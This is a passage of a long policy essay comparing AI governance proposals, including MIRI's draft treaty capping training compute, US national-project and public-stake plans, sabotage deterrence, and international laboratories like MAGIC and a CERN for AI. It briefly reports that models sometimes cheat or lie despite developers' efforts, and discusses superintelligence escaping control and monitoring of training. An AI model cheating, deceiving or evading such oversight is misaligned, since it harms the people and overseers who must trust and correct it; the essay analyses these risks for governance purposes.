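Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the proposal in detail. They work in MIRI's governance team, and their draft, by MIRI's *Summary* (2026), runs to more than fifty pages with its appendices. It defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can predict which training run will produce one, so the draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations used in training:

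| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup>, to retrain a model older than the agreement | Banned |

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit, and DeepSeek-V3 had used three times the limit. The draft would let people keep using these models. It limits retraining rather than use because many of the models have open weights that nobody can recall.

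Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Such a cluster would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, but concede that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The plan needs a great deal of public control, but companies would still own their chips.

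Inspectors would monitor the use of the declared chips with cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of the owners' calculations. If they could not verify how the chips were used, the owner would have to switch them off. For a training run in the middle band, the developer would hand over its code and data for review and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

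The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research. In 2021, Yudkowsky wanted laboratories to choose this secrecy, and the draft would make it law. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the cluster limit would have to shrink from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years to give the same protection.

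Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of any country trying to build superintelligence, including one that had never signed. A member could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

The inspection rules have a serious gap because a surprise inspection of a suspected secret site needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, and they are the two countries best placed to cheat. The draft relies on spying and on whistleblowers, who would receive asylum, to make up for this.

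The draft also restricts training far more than it restricts the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues thought this was enough in August 2025, when it was not obvious that models could speed up AI research much. Models now do part of that research, so the draft needs stronger rules on their use. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the proposal in conference proceedings in July, they still conceded that the political will for it did not exist.

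### The draft against Yudkowsky's old objections

Yudkowsky did not write the draft, but it deals with most of the objections he raised between 2001 and 2008:

| Yudkowsky's objection | What the draft does |
|---|---|
| Officials cannot tell whether a design is safe. | It bans powerful new models, so nobody has to certify one as safe. |
| A law that prescribes an AI's values could be fatal. | It prescribes no values. |
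| Chips will keep improving while AI projects wait. | It bans research on better AI chips and monitors chip factories. |
| Countries that ignore the rules will gain the advantage. | It allows sanctions, sabotage and military strikes against them. |
| A plan that needs everyone's cooperation will fail. | It starts with two powerful countries, which press the rest to join. |
| Legislators do not understand how little they know. | It gives two governments control of the rules. |

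The draft treaty is much closer to Hibbard's plan than to anything the institute supported in 2001. Hibbard also wanted to register large clusters, inspect them and control the supply of chips. His limit for a learning machine was 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, almost exactly what one H100 performs at 16-bit precision, so MIRI's limit for an unmonitored cluster is about sixteen times his. The draft improves on his rule by also counting total operations.

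The draft treaty has no good answer to the objection about legislators, since officials would still have to decide which methods to approve and which research to ban. Yudkowsky once feared that such decisions would spoil the best project. The draft can tolerate bad decisions because it does not rely on any project succeeding.

### What changed and what did not

This loss of confidence explains most of the reversal. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected that making an AI Friendly would be a small part of the work. In 2018 Soares still thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough of the confusion in time. By 2024 MIRI thought success very unlikely. Yudkowsky's fear that clumsy laws would ruin a capable project no longer applied once he believed that no project had a chance.

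He also stopped believing that it was enough for a good leader to be ahead. In 2001 he had counted on the most capable researchers. In 2021 he thought DeepMind would probably build AGI first, and that some people there and at Anthropic would rather cooperate than destroy the world. But he expected less careful companies and foreign intelligence agencies to follow within about two years.

As MIRI came to see computing power as more important, a ban began to look practical, because inspectors can look for chips. MIRI still fears a sudden insight, and the research ban is meant to prevent one. The draft is also based on a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky assumed in 2001. Scher and colleagues expect self-improvement to take months or a few years once AI can do AI research, which would leave inspectors some time to act.

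MIRI still believes that regulators can't recognise a safe design, that owning a superintelligence does not mean controlling it, and that a single careless project could kill everyone. In 2001 these beliefs were reasons to leave the best project alone. MIRI now has no project it trusts, so the same beliefs lead it to support a ban.

The weakest part of the case is the prediction that nobody will solve the problem in time. Scher and colleagues point out that users can easily get around models' safeguards and that models sometimes cheat or lie despite their developers' efforts. This is good evidence that present methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence about methods ten years from now. Some companies hope that AI will do the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGIs may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it. They add that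 even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt, so a reader need not share Yudkowsky's near-certainty to support the draft.

### Goertzel on who would hold the power

Goertzel (2025) replied to the book in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. He remembers Yudkowsky visiting Webmind in 2000 to persuade its staff to slow down or stop, while also showing them a programming language he was designing for building AGI himself. Goertzel criticised Yudkowsky in 2010 for moving from "AGI might kill everyone" to "AGI will", and thinks he still makes this mistake.

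He argues that intelligence and good values tend to develop together. His evidence is that mammals are cleverer and more compassionate than reptiles, and that training already influences how language models behave. The comparison with mammals is weak support because a machine may lack the bodily basis of human empathy, as Goertzel and Pitt had themselves warned. Training does influence models, but MIRI worries that good behaviour in training may not last once a model is much more powerful.

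Goertzel's political objection is stronger. He considers a halt nearly impossible. He expects fear of AGI either to push the work underground, where the least scrupulous developers would do it, or to lead to rules that give a small elite control. He would prefer thousands or millions of people to develop and govern AGI together in the open.

A hidden project would have trouble assembling thousands of chips, so the draft treaty deals fairly well with the first danger if AGI needs that many. Goertzel doesn't think AGI will come from larger language models, and he is building Hyperon on different principles. Scher and colleagues admit that other approaches might need far less computing, in which case their limits would fail. They would extend the research ban to those approaches, which could make Goertzel's work illegal.

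They also admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and question researchers. They answer that without a ban, a private company will probably build superintelligence first, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They suggest narrow powers and control by several countries as safeguards. Yet the draft lets the Executive Council alone amend the agreement for every member. The Council also reviews military strikes after they happen, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. Other countries would have good reason to share Goertzel's concern about a small elite.

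### More on the deaths a ban would cause

Max More, a leading figure on the Extropians list in the 1990s, raised a different objection when he debated Yudkowsky online in January 2026. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer openly sides with More's camp, reports More's argument that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that AGI could help prevent it. On this argument, a ban would lead to deaths even if nobody used force to enforce it.

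Almost 1 per cent of people die each year, so whether a ban would save lives overall depends on how long it lasted and how large the risk from AGI is. Suppose, very generously to More, that AGI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, and that a ban would remove all danger from it. If AGI built today had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, a ban would save more of the people now alive than would die during it only if it lasted less than about ten years. If the chance were 50 per cent, a ban of several decades would still save more of them than would die during it.

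This is awkward for Scher and colleagues, who rely on the 10 per cent figure but want to be able to halt development for decades. They concede that five years might reduce the risk substantially, though perhaps not enough. They can reply that extinction would prevent all future generations from living, which More's comparison leaves out. The draft also reduces the harm of waiting by encouraging specialised AI for drug discovery and medical research, but it is uncertain whether such tools could do much about ageing without AGI.

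Enforcing a treaty could also cause deaths. In the debate, Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He said he would count it a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war. Other participants preferred several imperfect layers of protection, such as vaccines against engineered diseases. These would help against people who misuse AI, but much less against a superintelligence that could get around them.

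## American proposals for a national AGI project or public stakes in AI companies

MIRI wants the American government to stop companies from building AGI. In November 2024, a congressional commission proposed that the government pay companies to build it as fast as possible. Since then, politicians on both the left and the right have taken up the idea that the public should own part of the companies, which would not necessarily require public spending on development.

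### The Commission's recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress on what trade with China means for national security, but cannot authorise spending. All twelve commissioners approved the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. Their top recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. They defined AGI as a system at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, but added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is much closer to superintelligence.

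The commissioners proposed that Congress fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also proposed that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the American system for defence orders, so suppliers would have to fill the project's orders before other customers'. Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, reported for Reuters that the Commission stressed partnerships between government and business but gave no investment strategy. The recommendation also named no sum and included nothing about making AGI safe, publishing research or letting outsiders inspect the work.

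The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also inexact on ownership. In the 1940s the government owned the main laboratories and factories and hired universities and companies to run them. Under the Commission's proposal, it would have hired companies that already owned their data centres and models. The word "acquiring" suggests that the government would at least get to use the AGI, but a customer can use a model without owning it or knowing how it works. In USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), the commissioners did propose public ownership of a factory for drones and other unmanned vehicles, with a contractor to run it.

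Congress has not created the AGI programme, and the Commission seems to have dropped the proposal, at least in public. Its published 2025 recommendations leave it out, though one recommendation, on advanced technology competition with China, is in a classified annex. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) includes a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to model weights. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary of the new recommendations, the Commission now wants independent security assessments of Chinese open-weight models before anyone uses them for critical infrastructure, national security or sensitive personal data. Permission to use them would expire after a fixed time. The Commission therefore now supports outside scrutiny of Chinese models rather than of the American AGI it proposed in 2024.

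### How large a project could be

Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how much the government could spend on a national AI project in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, a study for Epoch AI. They assumed that it would pool the private sector's chips and spend as large a share of GDP as it had on earlier projects. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of GDP in its most expensive year, and the same share in 2025 would be about $122 billion. The Apollo programme reached 0.8 per cent, or about $244 billion.

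They assumed Apollo-scale spending for three years, with four-fifths of it going on hardware. Each dollar spent on NVIDIA's H100 chips bought about 22 billion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and they expected this figure to improve by 30 per cent a year. They then supposed that the project used all its chips for a single 100-day training run. The chips would run at 40 per cent of their top speed, but with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the rate. The run would total 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations.

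Berg and Ho checked this by projecting NVIDIA's sales to American buyers. The projection gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, so they settled on 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> by the end of 2027. A training run of that size would be about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, 500 times as large as any run before July 2025, and 200,000 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

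Berg and Ho thought the project could probably get enough electricity. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could direct much of it to the project under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put some orders ahead of others. Berg and Ho were less sure the project could overcome other obstacles. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, buying on this scale would raise prices, and engineers usually need months of smaller experiments before attempting a much larger training run.

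Their check also shows that government money would add little, because companies were already on course to spend an average of about $230 billion a year on the hardware, nearly the whole Apollo-scale budget. Flynn (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June, on behalf of an industry association, that its members were investing "hundreds of billions of dollars" in American AI. Public money might have replaced investors for OpenAI in 2017, but in 2026 a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about as much as the industry already spends, or less.

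The government could, however, pool all the chips. Berg and Ho estimated that this would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, even without extra electricity, and bring progress forward by about a year. It would also end the race between American companies. That could make development safer, because fewer teams usually mean less danger in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. But the Commission wanted the project in order to race China, and a larger American project might make the Chinese government more willing to take risks.

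### Why a rival might sabotage it

The best-known objection to the Commission's plan is that China would not let the project finish. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a compound in the American desert full of top researchers and chips the government has commandeered. Chinese satellites could easily find it. China would have reason to fear the project whether it succeeded or failed, because success could let the United States dictate terms to everyone else, and failure could release an AI nobody controlled.

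AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, expect China to respond to an American national AGI project with sabotage. It might begin with cyberattacks that quietly spoil training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. They call this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to attack. They think the AI version already exists, because each superpower can disrupt the other's projects more easily than it can protect its own.

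They offer two historical precedents. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But nobody carried out either plan, and both countries got the bomb. The precedents show that people consider preventive attacks when they fear a rival's weapon, but not that governments will launch them.

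The objection also applies to private projects. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the largest companies' efforts as "AI Manhattan Projects" that are already under way. If Chinese leaders would attack a desert compound to prevent an American superintelligence, they would have much the same reason to attack a company's data centre in Texas. A government project that openly sought dominance would be more provocative, which counts against the Commission's stated purpose. The objection is weaker against public funding in general, since a government could pay for AI research without announcing a race for a decisive advantage.

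Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a voluntary halt, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and a treaty without verification would be "toothless". MIRI's draft relies on inspectors and the threat of force to address this problem. Deterrence by sabotage also requires each government to know roughly what its rivals are building, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend more transparency about data centres. An AGI project that kept its purpose and progress secret would make this kind of deterrence harder, because China might attack a harmless project by mistake or miss a dangerous one.

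### The Genesis Mission

The nearest thing to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. In the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), he calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the mission applies AI to science, and the order never mentions AGI.

Trump told the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines the supercomputers at its national laboratories with cloud computing and the government's scientific data. Researchers will use it to train specialised models and create AI agents that test hypotheses and run automated experiments. The fields include nuclear energy, biotechnology, materials and computer chips. The aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department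 Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

The order provides no money. Agencies can use their existing computers and laboratories, and can offer grants, prizes and fellowships as far as Congress has funded them. Axios' *Trump orders wide-ranging "Genesis Mission" to boost AI research* (2025) reported that officials gave no cost estimate, though they presented the mission as an exceptionally large mobilisation of federal science. The mission's size therefore depends on later budgets, and the order alone is not enough to compare it usefully with the $122 billion a year that Berg and Ho estimate.

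It gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one of them. The department's annual reports to the president, the first due on 24 November 2026, must cover the platform's condition, users, partnerships and scientific results, including publications. Trump did not ask for a section on safety or require the department to make the reports public.

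Universities and companies can take part, and the order specifically mentions students. But the department must vet everyone who uses the platform, follow the rules on classified information and exports, and protect its partners' trade secrets. Approved researchers get access to equipment and data they might not otherwise have, but the work still isn't open, and they have no authority to review the mission or stop it.

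These restrictions may be reasonable for a scientific platform that includes data from nuclear weapons laboratories. A government AGI project might have similar ones, since the same department would be an obvious place to put it.

### What happened in the Manhattan Project

Public ownership does not automatically bring democratic control. The original Manhattan Project was publicly owned, but most members of Congress voted for its budget without knowing what it was for. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about some of its factories but dropped the matter at the secretary of war's request. He received a full account only after he became president in April 1945.

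Some Manhattan Project physicists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton chose three in a million. Calculations put the risk lower, so the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race would accept a risk above 10 per cent, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

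Compton's caution was admirable, and the calculation was right. But a handful of scientists chose the limit for everyone on Earth, and colleagues within the project, including some excellent physicists, checked the physics. An AGI project would find its risks harder to check, because nobody yet has equations that give the probability of losing control of a superintelligence. An internal team under pressure to win would have to rely heavily on judgement. Bill Hibbard's 2003 plan for a government AGI project at least had the national academies oversee the reviewers.

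Secrecy also failed to keep the bomb from America's main rival, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet government, which therefore learned more about the project than most of the American officials who might have questioned it.

Fear of spies is again a leading argument for government involvement. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), all American frontier labs are "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. A government that took over AGI development for this reason would require security clearances, divide staff into groups that could not share information, and stop them publishing. This might protect the work better than a company could, but it would also remove most of the informal scrutiny that comes from researchers changing jobs, talking to journalists or resigning in public.

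Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, that events would push the government towards a national AGI project. He expected frightened officials to begin asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project, perhaps after discovering Chinese spies in the leading laboratories. A LessWrong reply, *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, compared AI with electricity, aerospace and the internet. A reader objected that those industries had no single difficult step for a government to control, while nuclear weapons need enriched uranium and advanced AI needs enormous clusters of chips. The reader also thought that methods for training AI more cheaply would become state secrets, so the government would bring the people who knew them into the project.

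The reader is probably right about the clusters. Methods would be harder to keep secret, because thousands of people in several countries now work on training large models, and Chinese developers release strong ones for anyone to download.

By the autumn of 2026, Washington was worried about AI, but much of the debate was about slowing its development. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow development and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Trump had dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier in the month, yet on 29 September he signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of the leading companies. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. These events do not rule out a national project, but they are not the response Aschenbrenner expected.

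A government could also run a national project without the secrecy of the original Manhattan Project. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposed a public project for safety research, in which companies would need security clearance to work on the most dangerous subjects. All AI companies under American jurisdiction would have to disclose their medium- and high-risk research. This would give officials much more information about private laboratories without making it public. Congress could add a reviewer who reported to it directly and had no part in running the project.

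The foundation points out that the Manhattan Project led to the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, which proposed international control of atomic energy and contributed to the idea behind today's nuclear inspectors. This is evidence that people who build a dangerous technology in secret may later support inspection. But the report came after the United States had used the bomb on two cities, and inspection of AGI might have to start before anyone finishes building it.

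### Sanders's plan for half the shares

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on their stock. The companies would pay in shares, which would go into a fund. AP (2026) reported that the tax would apply to any company with $200 million a year in AI sales, including new companies once they reached that level.

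*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, estimates the proposed fund's value at $7 trillion. If the fund paid out 5 per cent a year, it would distribute $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Sanders argues that AI companies built their products from humanity's collective knowledge and the creative work of tens of millions of people, so those people deserve part of the proceeds. He also wants the public to have the "ability to slow it down".

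The bill would create an Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would choose its seven members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The members would vote the public's shares, block decisions they thought would hurt Americans and press for better ones. Sanders points to more than a hundred existing sovereign wealth funds, including those of Norway and Alaska. These funds are good precedents for sharing wealth, but Norway's holds mostly small stakes in thousands of foreign firms, which makes them a poor model for controlling companies.

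A fund that owned half of every leading American developer could make the race between them less dangerous, because it would profit no matter which one won. Bostrom suggested in 2017 that developers might rush less if they owned shares in each other. The fund's commissioners would have little financial reason to let one company cut its precautions to beat another. They would still have to worry about Chinese developers, and half the members might want to go faster.

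The $1,000 payments, however, could make it harder for the commissioners to pause a dangerous project. If a pause halved the companies' value, a 5 per cent payment would fall to about $500, and voters who had come to depend on the money might object. The fund would also need cash for the payments. Fast-growing companies seldom pay large dividends, and if the fund sold shares instead, it would gradually give up its votes.

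Sanders's office writes that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if AI stocks fell. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, but a fund that owned half of a company would still bear half of any fall in its value.

The plan would also require a firm with both AI and other businesses to separate them within 90 days. According to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*, the AI company could not lend to the other businesses, own shares in them or have the same directors. A company like Google would presumably have to find new investors for AI research that its advertising profits now support. Ninety days is very little time for this, though any resulting slowdown in AI development may be acceptable to Senator Sanders, who wants the public to be able to slow it down.

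The sales threshold gives companies just below it a reason not to grow. The owners of a young company with $190 million in sales would lose half their shares if it became slightly more successful. Investors in companies that have yet to reach the threshold would all expect to pay the tax later, even though it is called "one-time."

Sanders's press release contains no requirement that the companies publish research or that the commissioners appoint safety inspectors. Shareholders can't normally read a company's code or watch its experiments, but with half the votes the commissioners could demand much more access and order a company to release its test results. That would depend on whether they wanted to and knew what to ask for.

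The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, according to Fortune (2026), and Congress has not passed it.

### The Trump administration's stakes

On the right, Trump has adopted a smaller version of the same idea. In 2025 his officials took a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel as they closed out a grant from the Biden administration. By July 2026 the stake was worth five times what the government had paid, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026). By then the administration had announced similar deals with more than two dozen companies, in industries from rare earths to energy.

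In June 2026, Trump said he wanted AI companies to give something back to the public and that he would discuss it with 12 or 15 of their executives. Fortune reported that the White House had not explained how large a stake it wanted or what it would do with the shares. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, a federal scheme of investment accounts for children.

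Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) cites reports from early July that OpenAI itself had proposed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares, then worth about $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. If the stake paid out 5 per cent a year, as Sanders imagines for his fund, each person would get about $6 a year.

A 5 per cent government stake in OpenAI was still under discussion in July, and the safety accord that executives signed with Trump in September was separate. The stake would give the government little influence, since the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint the company's directors. The government might learn a little more about OpenAI's finances. It would get no obvious right to inspect a model or delay its release, though it could ask for both rights as conditions of a deal.

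A gift of shares would also not pay for AI research. The government could instead buy newly issued shares, but at 2026 valuations even $42.6 billion would buy only about 5% of the company.

### Whose interests the shares would serve

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes all of these proposals. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalisation. He argues that people discover which ideas work through competition, and that if the government owns part of the industry, officials will end up choosing which firms to support and which technologies to develop. He also worries about the effect on free speech.

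Thierer's argument about competition is stronger against Sanders's plan than against a passive 5 per cent stake, whose owner need not choose any technology. It is stronger still against the Commission's project, in which officials would pick companies for contracts and give them first access to chips. His alternatives are broad taxes and rules that apply to all companies. A tax could share the gains from AI without giving politicians votes in any company, which is a good answer to people who mainly want the money. A tax does less for people who want a say before a company makes a dangerous decision, and they would have to rely on the rules.

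Government shareholdings in AI companies could endanger speech. Millions of people ask chatbots about politics and the news, and a president with influence over the companies could press them to change the answers. Presidents can already threaten a company with lawsuits, regulation or the loss of contracts, but shares would let them apply pressure less publicly. Sanders's proposal offers some protection through its bipartisan list and Senate confirmation. The administration has not described any comparable protection for its own stakes.

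Mike Masnick, writing for Techdirt, describes the proposal as Trump demanding a share of the companies in return for not attacking them. Reports that OpenAI made its offer to reduce political pressure in Washington fit this view, though they don't show that anyone made a threat. Masnick also asks how the public would receive the money, which the administration had not explained.

Wilkins and Tucker support public ownership but share some of this concern. They complain that the administration made its deals with little or no public debate, and that Lutnick justified the Intel stake mostly on grounds of national security and a better return for taxpayers. They think the important question is whether the public will have a meaningful say in how a few companies change work and public discussion. They cite Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel as companies that governments own wholly or partly,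 and argue that such stakes help keep jobs at home and bring company policy closer to the national interest.

These examples show that public ownership can coexist with a market economy. They are less useful as evidence about safety, because a government shareholder has mixed motives. The German state of Lower Saxony, for example, held a fifth of Volkswagen's votes and had seats on its supervisory board while the company was cheating on emissions tests. American regulators and outside researchers exposed the fraud.

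A federal stake in OpenAI could create the same conflict of interest. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 the Justice Department supported OpenAI in its copyright dispute with The New York Times, while Florida asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. There is no evidence that the proposed stake affected the department's position. But if the government owned 5 per cent of OpenAI, it would gain financially whenever its lawyers helped the company win. People would also have reason to doubt the government's safety findings about the company, and Florida would be a more credible critic because it would own no shares.

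Congress can secure openness by making it a condition of public funding. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with Chinese models on both price and performance. If Congress funded such a model and required the developer to publish its weights, training data and safety tests, any researcher could examine them. Because nobody can recall published weights, outside reviewers would need to test the model before its release and have the power to delay it.

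## Proposals for an international, publicly funded AI laboratory

If several countries owned an AGI laboratory together, each could monitor the others, which is impossible inside a purely national project. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed one secure laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on the most advanced AI. Plans for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, would pool public money for shared research and leave companies free to continue their own. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought suggested that a coalition of countries could build AGI together and share the ownership and votes, as Intelsat's members did with the first global satellite network.

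The proposal for a "CERN for AI" has many versions. The one in the table comes from *Building CERN for AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels.

| | MAGIC | CERN for AI | Intelsat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member states, in shares the plan leaves open | The EU, member countries and companies | Member states, in proportion to their stakes |
| Who votes | The plan leaves this open | The partners in an EU body | Member states, in proportion to their stakes |
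| What it publishes | Results that pass a safety review | Shared research, though it sells licences to some technology | Whatever the members agree to release |
| Who inspects | Members check each other's compliance with the ban | EU auditors check the accounts | The co-owners |

### MAGIC's monopoly

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that auditing a model only after training is too late, because an advanced system might improve rapidly while it is being trained. They say somebody must monitor the process and be able to stop it. They conclude that all the most advanced work must happen in one place and be banned everywhere else.

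The argument does not fully support that conclusion, because inspectors could watch training in several laboratories at once, as Hibbard proposed in 2003. A better reason for a monopoly is that a laboratory with no competitors can stop for years without falling behind. *Taking control* (2023), which restates the plan, argues that a cap on everybody else's computing would let MAGIC study how to control powerful AI without getting drawn into a race.

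Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations for training runs outside MAGIC, the same as in MIRI's draft treaty and about a twentieth of what GPT-4 needed. Governments would order cloud companies to refuse anything larger. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would require no new domestic monitoring, since cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. But Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so they would police themselves unless a government sent inspectors. Member countries would also keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to export chips, designs or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

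MAGIC's researchers would start with models at about GPT-4's level and try to build something equally capable that they could prove safe. They would slowly make it more powerful only once they had that proof. Without one, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. Goertzel doubted that anyone could ever supply such a proof, and nobody can do so for a large model today, so MAGIC might never get past this stage. Hausenloy and colleagues could accept that, but countries that had joined for the economic benefits might not. In the meantime, the plan offers those countries the results of narrow systems for problems such as curing cancer. MAGIC would build these systems first and share the results with every member, since copying a discovery costs almost nothing.

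MAGIC would be very secretive. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate groups under "lifestyle monitoring" and could go to prison for revealing classified information. Staff would review research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues give a good reason for this secrecy. If MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a smaller opaque model, the system would be easier to understand, but anyone who applied the method to the largest existing models could make them far more powerful.

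The same secrecy makes MAGIC hard to inspect. Members would verify that the others enforced the ban, but the plan includes little about checking MAGIC itself beyond a suggestion that an auditing body like the International Atomic Energy Agency could complement the laboratory. Such auditors would need experience with frontier systems, which they could legally get only at MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues expect many countries to take part in the ban but few to join the most sensitive research. A government without scientists inside the laboratory would have to rely on its assurances that its AI was safe.

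The plan includes no budget or voting rules and, by design, does not cover whether governments would agree to it. The lack of voting rules is the more serious gap, because someone has to decide when the laboratory moves on to a more powerful system, and the United States and China could easily disagree.

Hausenloy and colleagues take encouragement from the Montreal Protocol, under which every country agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But countries gave up very little under the protocol because manufacturers had substitutes to sell, whereas a country that gave up AGI might think it was losing a decisive advantage in war.

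### CERN's budget and CERN's rules

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, and it now has more than twenty members. They contribute roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on the governing council, so Germany, which pays about a fifth of the contributions, has as many votes as Greece. The annual budget is around 1.3 billion Swiss francs. The materials for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest machine, cost a little over 4 billion francs, a cost the members could spread over many years.

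CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. This helps explain why large countries tolerate equal votes. A government that loses a vote about which particle to look for still gets the results, and a discovery like the Higgs boson has no direct commercial or military use.

CFG estimates that its CERN for AI would need €30 to 35 billion over its first three years, or about eight times CERN's budget each year. Most of the money would come from the EU, member countries and selected companies, and the laboratory would earn additional income by licensing its technology and renting out computing power. CFG favours making it a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body in which public and private partners share the work, because this structure combines public accountability with some of the freedom of a start-up.

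The licensing income is hard to reconcile with CERN's rule on publication, since companies won't pay for technology they can download free. The laboratory could publish basic research and charge for finished models, but its industrial partners would then have a reason to classify as much as possible as a product. Governments would have reasons for secrecy too. If the laboratory built a model that could find flaws in other countries' military software, at least one defence ministry would probably object to making it public.

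A large AI model is also easier to copy than CERN's collider. Anyone can read CERN's papers, but using them to build another collider would take a 27-kilometre tunnel and billions of francs. A large model's weights fit on a few hard drives, so theft or careless publication would give others the model itself.

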